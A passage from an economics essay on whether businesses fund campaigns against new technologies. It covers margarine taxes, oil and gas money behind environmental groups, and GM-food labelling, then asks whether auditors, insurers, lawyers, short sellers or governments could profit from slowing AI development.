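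President Truman signed the repeal of the ten-cent tax in 1950. American Heritage's *Time Machine* describes the episode as a fair-trade rule that had turned into simple protectionism. Some state bans on yellow margarine lasted longer, and the last two, in Minnesota and Wisconsin, were gone by 1967, according to Classic City News. Canada banned all margarine from 1886 to 1948, except during a butter shortage around the First World War, and Quebec didn't allow yellow margarine until 2008. Dupré (1999), in *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter*, writes that no other food has met such harsh treatment around the world, and compares the United States and Canada using the theory that organised interests shape regulation.

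There seems to be no reliable figure for what the dairy industry spent on lobbying. It may not have needed much, because farmers had many votes and the margarine makers were new and fairly small. Dairy farmers also had a respectable argument, since some sellers passed margarine off as butter. A clear label would have dealt with that fraud. The tax also raised the price of honestly sold margarine, which is a good sign that protecting consumers wasn't its only purpose.

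Even so, the dairy industry only slowed the spread of margarine. Butter prices rose sharply in the 1940s, and public opinion turned against the margarine tax. A restriction that raises the price of a popular product is probably hardest to defend when the alternative becomes expensive.

### An oilman's gift to Friends of the Earth

Around 1970, Robert O. Anderson, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, gave the environmentalist David Brower money to start Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against nuclear power. Supporters of nuclear power often cite this gift. Adams (2013), in *Robert O. Anderson*, puts it at $200,000, or about $1.3 million in 2019 prices. RPMA Networks' *Founded for oil money by a nuclear opponent* gives $80,000. Both sources are hostile to Friends of the Earth, and neither figure is certain.

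Brower had begun to oppose nuclear power before the gift, in the mid-1960s, when he ran the Sierra Club. He feared radiation, terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the Club's board still preferred reactors to dams that would flood scenic valleys. Brower lost his job in 1969 because of that disagreement and his overspending. According to FoundSF's *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*, the dissenters left to found Friends of the Earth largely because of a fight over the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

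Adams, a former nuclear submarine officer who promotes nuclear energy, thinks Anderson wanted to hold back a competitor to oil, but he has little direct evidence. He argues that oil executives had a motive and often met in private, and he quotes an account of a 1956 mission to Saudi Arabia in which a Robert Anderson warned the king that nuclear energy could make oil worthless. But that envoy was almost certainly Robert B. Anderson, who became Treasury secretary the following year, not the head of Atlantic Richfield.

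Other evidence weakens the case for a plot. Anderson's obituary in The New York Times said he favoured nuclear power. Adams acknowledges this but dismisses it as an easy thing to say in public. Anderson also helped found several other environmental organisations, including the Worldwatch Institute, according to Powerbase's *Robert O. Anderson*, so he may simply have liked supporting environmental causes. When Adams interviewed Brower's biographer, Tom Turner, for Atomic Insights' *Atomic Show #256*, Turner couldn't explain the gift, except to say that Anderson and Brower weren't friends.

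Despite Anderson's money, Friends of the Earth soon opposed the Alaska oil pipeline, one of Atlantic Richfield's main projects. *Wilderness Society v. Hickel*, an April 1970 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, lists the group as a plaintiff and an Atlantic Richfield subsidiary among the companies involved. Turner said Anderson gave no more money after the group opposed the pipeline.

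The gift probably helped Friends of the Earth grow faster, but the group didn't stop Diablo Canyon, which opened in 1985.

### Gas money against coal

The commercial motive is much clearer in the Sierra Club's case. The Club began its Beyond Coal campaign in 2002, at first to stop utilities from building new coal plants. Between 2007 and 2010 it received more than $26 million from people and companies tied to Chesapeake Energy, one of the largest US gas producers. Michael Brune, the Club's director from 2010, gave this figure in Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*. In 2012, TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* revealed the gifts, which the Club had kept anonymous, and put them at over $25 million, mostly from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon.

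Utilities that close coal plants often burn more gas. Chesapeake acknowledged its interest after the story came out, saying that it and the Club had both wanted "the expanded use of natural gas".

The donations can't have caused the Club's opposition to coal, which began five years earlier, but they could have softened its view of gas. Brune's predecessor, Carl Pope, told an industry magazine in early 2008 that gas was the best of the fossil fuels, and in 2009 he travelled with McClendon to promote gas over coal. But many environmentalists at the time saw gas as a useful step away from coal, so Pope might have said the same without the donations. Brune says they came with no conditions.

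The Club's behaviour after it gave up the money partly tests whether the donations had bought its position on gas. In September 2010, its chair wrote that the Club still saw gas as a "flawed but necessary transition fuel", although the donations no longer gave it a reason to hold that position.

The donations may have bought some restraint instead. In Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), local activists recalled wondering why the national organisation had held back on fracking, the method of breaking rock underground to release gas, when the practice was already doing damage in Pennsylvania and Texas. Some were relieved when Brune finally explained where the money had come from. By early 2012 the Club wanted to skip gas wherever possible. But within about two years it had also gained a more confrontational director and heard much more about the risks of fracking, so nobody can say how much of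 the change came from losing the donor.

Brune told TIME that the Club turned down another $30 million from Chesapeake, a quarter of its yearly budget. That implies a budget of about $120 million, of which Chesapeake's gifts would have made up roughly 5% to 7% a year. Chesapeake says the two sides agreed to end the gifts, while Brune says the Club decided alone.

Michael Bloomberg, who made his fortune from financial data, gave the Beyond Coal campaign $50 million in 2011. A decade later, his foundation's support had passed $174 million, according to The Conversation's *What's really driving coal power's demise*. By then the campaign was also trying to close existing plants, often through lawsuits and pressure on utilities.

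The Beyond Coal campaign may have worked rather well. *Kicking Ash* (Drake and York, 2021) followed coal-fired generating units from 2008 to 2016 and estimated how different pressures affected how long each kept running. When Beyond Coal targeted a unit, the unit's expected life fell by an average of 24.4 months, the largest effect per unit of any pressure studied. A federal rule on air pollution that drifts across state lines shortened it by about 21 months, but had a larger total effect because it applied to many more units. The climate gains were smaller than the closures suggest, because other coal units took over about 40% of the lost generation.

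A second study suggests the campaign could explain much less of coal's decline. US coal production fell 37% between 2008 and 2016. *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors* (Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, 2018) attributes 92% of the fall to gas becoming cheaper relative to coal and another 6% to environmental regulations. It didn't measure activism separately.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a utility can burn much less coal without closing a plant, and activists can close a plant that was hardly running. Still, Drake and York found that steadier gas prices sped up closures but found no evidence that the price level did, which is surprising if cheap gas was ruining coal. Activists also had good reason to target plants that were already struggling, and a statistical model can adjust only for weaknesses included in its data. The campaign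 probably brought some closures forward, though perhaps by less than two years. Gas companies hurt coal far more by selling cheap gas than by donating to the Sierra Club.

### Labels on genetically modified food

California's Proposition 37, which went to a statewide vote in November 2012, would have required labels on genetically modified food. Both sides got much of their money from businesses with a stake in the result.

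Opponents raised $44 million of the $54.6 million total, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *What's in a name?* Monsanto, which sold genetically modified seeds, gave $8.1 million, and the chemical company DuPont gave $5.4 million. Together they outspent the entire campaign in favour. Other large donors, including PepsiCo, Coca-Cola, Kraft, Bayer and Syngenta, each gave between $1.7 million and $2.1 million, according to Food Safety News' *Big Setback for Right to Know About GM Foods* (2012).

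The campaign for labels had about $10.6 million. UC Davis School of Law (2012) found that most of the campaign's support came from organic farmers and the natural-food industry. Certified organic food can't contain genetically modified ingredients, so only competing products would have carried the labels. The largest donors were the Organic Consumers Association, with $1.7 million, and the health-products seller Mercola.com, with $1.1 million. But Kent Whealy, who worked to preserve old seed varieties, gave $1 million, and his motive was probably not commercial.

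Common Dreams' *Big Agriculture Bankrolls Defeat of California's Proposition 37* (2012) cites a poll from around the start of October that showed Proposition 37 ahead by 59% to 28%. Opponents spent nearly $27 million on advertisements warning of bureaucracy and higher food prices. The measure lost with 47% of the vote.

The advertisements probably changed some minds, but the drop from 59% to 47% doesn't measure their effect. Support for ballot measures often falls as the vote approaches, because people who are unsure tend to vote no. The law's supporters also had the harder job of changing existing policy.

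Opponents spent so much partly because the vote mattered outside California. The measure would have created the first comprehensive labelling law in the United States, and UC Davis School of Law expected other states to consider similar rules. More than a dozen states had considered labelling bills that year, but none had passed one. Vermont passed a law in 2014, but two years later Congress replaced it with a national rule that let companies put the information behind a scannable code. The food industry thus got the kind of preemption AI companies want, though it had to accept a weak federal standard.

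### Climate lobbying

Supporters of limits on fossil fuels also had industry allies, the wind and solar companies. In *The climate lobby* (2018), the sociologist Robert Brulle found that US organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying on climate change between 2000 and 2016. Renewable energy companies spent about $79 million and environmental groups about $48 million. Electric utilities, fossil fuel companies and transport companies together spent almost $1.2 billion, more than nine times as much as those two groups combined.

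That ratio probably overstates how badly the supporters of climate laws were outspent, because Brulle sorted the money by industry rather than by what each company wanted. A utility with many nuclear reactors could profit from a law that raised the cost of burning coal, just as some companies expected to gain from the 2009 climate bill. The count also leaves out advertising and campaign donations.

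Congress passed no general limit on greenhouse gas emissions in those years. Opponents of coal did better with regulators, courts and individual utilities, where Beyond Coal did much of its work. Environmental groups spent $48 million on climate lobbying over 17 years, less than Bloomberg's first gift to Beyond Coal. Money spent to restrict a technology may therefore achieve more when a group can win one plant at a time than when it needs a majority in the Senate.

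### How much commercial backing mattered

| Technology | Who paid its opponents | Known sums | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines | Nobody; labourers acted for themselves | None | The army ended the riots; adoption may have slowed locally |
| Margarine | Dairy industry | Unknown | Federal taxes from 1886 to 1950 |
| Nuclear power | An oil executive, among others | $80,000 or $200,000 from him | Diablo Canyon opened anyway |
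| Coal power | A gas company, then Bloomberg's foundation | $26 million, then $174 million | Earlier closures, by one estimate |
| Genetically modified food | Mostly organic and natural-food businesses | $10.6 million, against $44 million | Proposition 37 lost |
| Fossil fuels in general | Environmental groups and renewable energy companies | $127 million, against almost $1.2 billion | No general federal limit on emissions |

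Opponents of five of these six technologies got money from a business or an executive who might have gained from restriction. The exception, the movement against threshing machines, ended within about two years. That fits the idea that lasting opposition needs business funding, but the size of the payments fits it less well. Anderson's gift was a one-off, and Friends of the Earth survived without him. Beyond Coal started before Chesapeake's money arrived and grew after it stopped. Only the campaigns over margarine and food labels clearly depended on a competing industry, and one of those two campaigns lost.

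The strength of their opponents may explain why. Dairy farmers fought a few dozen new manufacturers, while organic food companies fought some of the largest seed, chemical and food companies in the world. An industry is probably easiest to restrict before it gets rich, and AI companies are now much closer in wealth to Monsanto than to the early margarine makers.

Beyond Coal after 2010 is the best example of a campaign that succeeded without a commercial funder, if Drake and York are right about its effect. The campaign against the American supersonic airliner, for which Congress cut off funding in 1971, might be another. Mother Earth News' *Dave Brower Environmental Activist* says people credited Friends of the Earth as the main force behind the airliner's defeat. But the group had started with an oilman's money, and the airliner also faced serious doubts about its cost.

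Anderson stopped giving when Friends of the Earth fought his company's pipeline, and the Sierra Club broke with Chesapeake as the club turned against gas. Businesses often fund restrictions on their competitors but seldom on themselves. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are unusual because the company would be subject to the safeguards it wants.

These six cases are famous partly because of who paid, so the five with a commercial payer can't show how often businesses fund opposition to technology in general. Reporters pursued the Sierra Club's money from the gas industry because it was secret and embarrassing, whereas a village that complained about a new machine for a year and then got used to it would leave hardly any record. Payments that nobody discovered would make the count too low.

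The most successful opponents may be missing too, because a technology stopped early enough would leave no industry and little for historians to study. The theory of political losers came from the observation that old firms and skilled workers seldom blocked a major technology. That observation has the same weakness, because a technology usually has to spread before anyone calls it major.

A fairer sample would start with technologies chosen before anyone knew what became of them, such as a random selection of one year's patents. Researchers could then look for opponents and their donors, much as Leech and colleagues did when they picked 98 policy issues at random. Most of the inventions probably had no organised opponents.

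## Can anyone make a profit by impeding AI?

Several kinds of business can profit from conditions on AI, but hardly anyone can profit from stopping it. Auditors, lawyers, copyright holders and some insurers earn money from companies that build or use AI, so they would lose customers in a halt. An investor who bets against AI shares could gain from a halt, but the bet would have to be enormous to justify paying for even a small campaign.

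The basic obstacle is free riding. A pause that prevented a catastrophe would protect everyone, whether or not they had paid for it, so nobody can sell it to individual customers. A business that wants to profit from restriction therefore needs a side effect it can keep for itself, such as an audit fee, a licence payment, a rival's delay or a fall in a share price.

Many of these side effects come from tolls, meaning rules or court decisions that let AI development continue if companies pay someone or meet certain conditions. Whoever collects a toll usually earns more as AI grows and nothing once development stops.

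| Who might gain | How they would collect | Halt or toll? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that AI may replace | They keep their customers for longer | A halt would help, but most also want to use AI |
| Content owners | Licence fees and damages | Toll |
| Trailing AI developers | They catch up while the leader waits | A halt for the leader only |
| Auditors and safety vendors | Fees from AI companies | Toll |
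| Insurers | Extra premiums, or fewer claims | Toll |
| Lawyers | A share of damages | Toll |
| Short sellers | Falling share prices | Either, but a halt would pay more |

### Companies that compete with AI

A company whose product AI could replace has the most obvious commercial reason to want a halt. If a firm earns $500 million a year from work that AI will soon do for almost nothing, each year of delay could be worth up to $500 million to it. But every other threatened firm would benefit from the same delay without paying for it, and the firm that did pay would lose the chance to cut its own costs with AI.

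Some established companies are using AI to replace staff. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 because AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year, according to *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). Companies in this position are more likely to pay for a rule that protects their own trade, such as a requirement that a licensed accountant approve every tax return, while using AI for everything the rule allows.

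Content owners, such as the publishers and record labels that have signed licensing deals, can usually earn more by charging AI companies than by stopping them. If the payments rise with use, the owner's income grows along with the AI company's. An owner who turned down every offer could still ask a court to forbid the use of its work, but that wouldn't stop anyone from training a model on other material.

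An AI developer that has fallen behind should prefer a pause that only forbids models more powerful than today's best, because it can keep working until it catches up. If every company had to stop where it is, the leader would keep its lead. Once the gap has closed, the trailing developer should want the government to lift the cap.

The 2023 call for a six-month pause would have worked this way, because it applied only to systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. He had been warning about AI for much longer, so the timing doesn't prove he had a commercial motive.

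Smaller developers made a different complaint in 2026. In August, a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others produced a voluntary framework for advanced AI. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the rules private and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. A small company that can't see the rules may fear that its largest competitors will shape them. That fear is closer to the old worry about raising rivals' costs than to a wish to halt AI.

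### Auditors, insurers and lawyers

AI companies are about to become regular customers for safety audits. In December 2026, the six companies that signed the White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They are also due to announce a timeline for technical safety controls by then, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the promises are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

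The auditors' fees are unknown. If each company paid $5 million a year, auditors would take in $30 million, nearly three times the identifiable advocacy money from the largest AI safety donors in 2025.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, and wants stricter rules on who may do them. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord leaves a gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to assess an AI company or what counts as independence. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent reviews of auditors' work. These rules would probably make audits more trustworthy. They would also favour accredited firms such as hers over cheaper competitors, and Stigler expected industries to ask for rules of this kind.

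Desai also praises a new certification scheme for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. Because the systems keep changing, retesting makes sense and gives auditors a steady income. If development stopped, auditors would lose much of this work, though somebody would still have to check that it had stopped.

Auditors benefit from more audits, but not necessarily from harsh ones, because an auditor who delivers a damning report could lose the client.

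Insurers can respond to AI risk by refusing to cover it or by charging to cover it. S&P Global reports that American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for claims involving AI, while the start-up Testudo wants to sell cover for such risks. Generative AI was a "very big topic" in the forms insurers filed in early 2026, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) from Big “I”, an association of insurance agents.

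Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes standard clauses that exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from a company's general liability coverage. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects most types of policy to include some kind of AI exclusion soon. But she thinks broad exclusions could make policies harder to sell, and that some insurers will charge an additional premium instead.

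An insurance exclusion can restrict AI without a new law, because a hospital that can't insure an AI tool may decide not to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard clauses, sees them as a way to keep insurance available, since an insurer that can't exclude a risk may refuse to cover the business at all. Insurers have reason to support safety rules that make claims less frequent or easier to predict. They have much less reason to support a halt, which would leave them with no AI risk to charge for.

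Insurers also have little to gain from preventing the worst outcomes. An insurer with $30 billion to pay claims can lose at most $30 billion, so a $30 billion disaster and the extinction of humanity would cost it the same. Frequent, moderately expensive accidents matter much more to its profits.

Lawyers have more AI cases every year. There were nearly 11 times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021, and more than twice as many as in 2024, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. Patent, copyright and personal injury claims each made up a little over a tenth of the cases.

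Lawyers who work for a share of the damages need a defendant that has already harmed someone and can afford to pay, as Anthropic could in the case over pirated books. They should therefore favour laws that make AI companies liable for harm, and they earn more if the companies stay rich.

All three professions are already organised, so they could become steadier supporters of safeguards than the public has been. But a group that wants to halt AI would be asking them to fund a campaign that would end a growing business.

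### Betting against AI shares

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return to the lender, keeping the difference if the price has fallen. Someone who shorted AI companies and then funded a campaign to restrict them could profit while benefiting the public. Unlike an auditor, this investor would gain more from a halt than from a mild rule.

Bets against AI shares can pay. Nvidia's short sellers gained $14.7 billion in the ten trading days to 9 November 2026, the most on any US stock in at least ten years (Hillerberg, *Nvidia short sellers beat GameStop*, 2026). Hedge funds had increased their bets against large US technology companies in October because they doubted that AI shares were worth their prices (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds increase short bets against Big Tech*, 2026). Investors can now also bet directly against two newly listed AI developers. SpaceX,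 which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in its June IPO, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

But short sellers can free ride too. If a restriction lowers Nvidia's share price, everyone who has bet against Nvidia gains, including those who paid nothing for the campaign. An investor has a financial reason to fund the campaign only if their own bet is large enough for the expected gain to exceed their contribution.

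Suppose an investor spends $2 million on a campaign that raises the chance of a restriction by one percentage point, and the restriction would cut share prices by 30%. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3 cents, per dollar of shares shorted, so the investor would need to short about $667 million of shares to break even. In general, the break-even short position is *C*/(*q* × *f*), where *C* is the cost of the campaign, *q* is the increase in the chance of the restriction, and *f* is the fraction by which the restriction would cut share prices.

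The investor could make a smaller bet if the campaign were more persuasive. If the same $2 million raised the chance by five points, shorting $133 million of shares would be enough. If the campaign instead added one point to the chance of a milder law, such as a reporting rule that cut prices by only 1%, the investor would need to short $20 billion of shares.

The market is big enough for a $667 million bet, which is less than 1% of what Anthropic alone raised in November. Keeping the position open is harder, because short sellers pay to borrow shares. If borrowing costs 0.25% a year, the fee uses up five sixths of the expected gain after one year, and the investor needs a $4 billion position to break even. After two years the investor loses money on average however large the bet is, and a campaign for a new law can easily take that long.

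AI shares may also rise in the meantime. If they returned four percentage points a year more than cash, a $667 million short position would lose about $27 million a year on average, more than 13 times the cost of the campaign. Taxes would raise the position needed to break even to about $844 million, because a company pays the 21% corporate rate on its trading profits but can't deduct its spending on lobbying.

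The investor could avoid most of these costs by closing the position quickly. If traders notice that a restriction has become one percentage point more likely, the share price should fall by about 0.3% at once, long before any law passes, and the investor would gain about $2 million. But a volatile share can easily move by 2% in a day for unrelated reasons, which would gain or lose the investor about $13 million. The campaign's effect would therefore be very hard to distinguish from luck.

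People who fear advanced AI have another reason not to make this bet. Someone who thinks AI will soon become powerful and dangerous probably expects AI companies to earn a lot of money first, and a short seller loses money while that happens. The bet could pay off if an early accident frightened investors or led governments to act, but not if the first serious accident caused human extinction.

Prices can also fall without any change in the law. In February 2026, a Citrini Research report about the economic effects of AI helped cause a sell-off. Alap Shah, an investment manager who co-wrote the report, then called for a tax on windfall gains from AI, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). Such a tax would be a toll, since it would raise money only if AI kept producing gains.

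### What happened to investors who tried this

The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman ran a campaign much like the one in the example, and it went badly. He had bet against Herbalife, which sells weight-loss shakes and vitamins, and called it an illegal pyramid scheme. He hired lobbyists, paid community groups to find victims, and had his agents ask politicians to write to regulators. Some of the letter writers didn't know a hedge fund manager was behind the campaign, according to Fortune's *The siege of Herbalife* (2015).

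In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission fined Herbalife $200 million but didn't call it a pyramid scheme. Fortune (2016) put Bill Ackman's total loss on his bet against the company at $500 million. Herbalife's shares kept rising, and by February 2018 Ackman had given up almost all of his position after more than five years, according to Fortune's *Bill Ackman Is Said to Cede Herbalife Fight, Ending 5-Year Saga* (2018). He was right that regulators would act against Herbalife, but they imposed a fine it could afford and let it stay in business. An investor who bet on a ban on AI could lose money in the same way if Congress passed safeguards instead.

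Betting against a company while campaigning against it is generally legal in the United States, but misleading other investors about one's own trades can be a crime. In June 2026 a federal jury convicted Andrew Left, a well-known short seller, on 13 of 17 counts. Prosecutors argued that he published extreme price targets while planning to close his positions almost immediately, and that he made over $21 million this way, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026). Prosecutors didn't have to show that his research was false. Fenwick expects him to appeal.

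Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the guilty verdict against Andrew Left would scare short sellers "into silence" (*Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*). Some had already changed what they disclose. The investment firm Muddy Waters now warns readers that it may close "possibly all" of a position once it publishes a report, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

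An investor who funded a campaign against AI could therefore reduce the legal risk by being open about the bet and about any plan to close it quickly. But disclosing the bet would give AI companies an easy way to discredit the campaign. The investor could also be guilty of insider trading if they traded on confidential information from an AI company's employee or a legislator's office, and a charity that worked for a trader's private benefit could lose its tax exemption.

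### Paying developers to stop

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can solve problems such as pollution by bargaining, if they can make and enforce deals cheaply. Suppose a factory earns $1 million from an activity that does $3 million of damage to its neighbours. The neighbours could pay the factory $2 million to stop, and each side would be $1 million better off. In principle, people who fear AI could pay its developers in the same way.

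Buying a leading AI developer would be very expensive. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports a valuation about 1,500 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Paying for a temporary pause would be cheaper. If a one-year pause delayed all of Anthropic's profits by a year, and its investors expected an 8% annual return, they would need about $110 billion in compensation. This assumes that competitors pause too. If they didn't, Anthropic would lose customers to them and would demand much more.

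Humanity as a whole could afford even the full price, which is less than $200 per person. But the money would be hard to collect, because people have the same reason to withhold it from a buyout as from a political campaign.

An offer to pay would also tempt companies to threaten projects they wouldn't otherwise pursue. Suppose a dangerous model would lose its developer $1 billion, so nobody has a reason to build it. If the developer knows that frightened donors will pay $5 billion to stop the project, it can announce the model, spend just enough to make the threat believable, and collect the money. Other companies could do the same, and the donors couldn't easily tell who was bluffing.

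Even an honest deal would attract new competitors. When one developer leaves the market, its customers need another supplier, so the remaining developers become more valuable and the next buyout costs more. Its researchers need new jobs, and some may start their own company.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a similar conclusion about companies that replace workers with AI. In their model, an agreement among only some companies doesn't fully solve the problem. Companies can't easily check each other's actions, and each can gain by breaking its promise. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so it would be easier to get them all to negotiate than in a market with many competitors. But secret training would still be hard to detect, and a company that broke the agreement could gain a lead its rivals might never close.

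Governments don't have to bargain in this way. They can forbid an activity without compensating companies for all the profits they lose, and can apply the ban to newcomers too.

### Could a slower pace pay for whole industries or countries?

Whole industries might profit from a slowdown in AI even if no single company could. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe how companies that lay off workers can hurt one another, because people without jobs buy less.

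Suppose an industry has ten equal firms. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm $50,000, but the worker's lost spending reduces the industry's sales by $60,000. The firm that replaces the worker loses only a tenth of those sales, or $6,000, so it gains $44,000. If all ten firms each replace one worker, each saves $50,000 but loses $60,000 in sales, leaving it $10,000 worse off than if they had all kept their workers.

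Five of the firms acting together would still automate, since they would save $50,000 on each worker they replaced and lose only $30,000 in sales. A tax of $54,000 per replaced worker would stop all ten from automating. No firm would then have to pay the tax, and every firm would be better off than if they had all automated. In such an industry, a trade association would have a commercial reason to lobby for a tax on its own members.

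Few real industries are like this, because most workers spend little of their pay on what their own industry sells. Someone who loses a job at a bank cuts back mainly on food, travel and housing, and hardly at all on banking. Other industries therefore lose most of the sales, so restraint would have to cover much of the economy to be profitable. Business as a whole is too large a group to organise easily. The model also concerns companies that use AI, so it supports a tax on automation better than a halt to research.

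AI developers might profit from slowing down together. They could keep selling their current models while spending less on building the next ones. That gives even a company with no concern for safety a reason to accept a slowdown that covers its competitors. But investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion presumably expect much better models, so a long pause could cost shareholders more than it saved. Competitors that privately agree to limit output may also break antitrust law, so developers would probably need a government to approve or impose the slowdown.

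Governments are better placed to gain because they can make everyone contribute through taxes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives an example of two countries that can either race to develop AI or pause together. In the example, the chance of a catastrophe is 40% if both race and 10% if both pause. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 1.0. Of the 1.5 difference, 0.9 comes from the lower risk and 0.6 from money saved on development.

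But a country that races while the other pauses gets 3.2, so each has a reason to cheat unless the other can detect it and respond. The values are illustrative, and no evidence supports the figures for what each country has at stake. Different numbers could make racing the better option for one of them. For example, a country that was far ahead might think a pause would mainly help its rival.

In the White House accord, the US government has so far asked companies to monitor and audit their models, but it has set no limit on how powerful the models may become. Team Human wants an international agreement to slow AI. Only national governments could make one, and they might gain from it. Until governments want such an agreement, its campaigners will have to rely mostly on donors and volunteers, because few businesses have a commercial reason to fund them.
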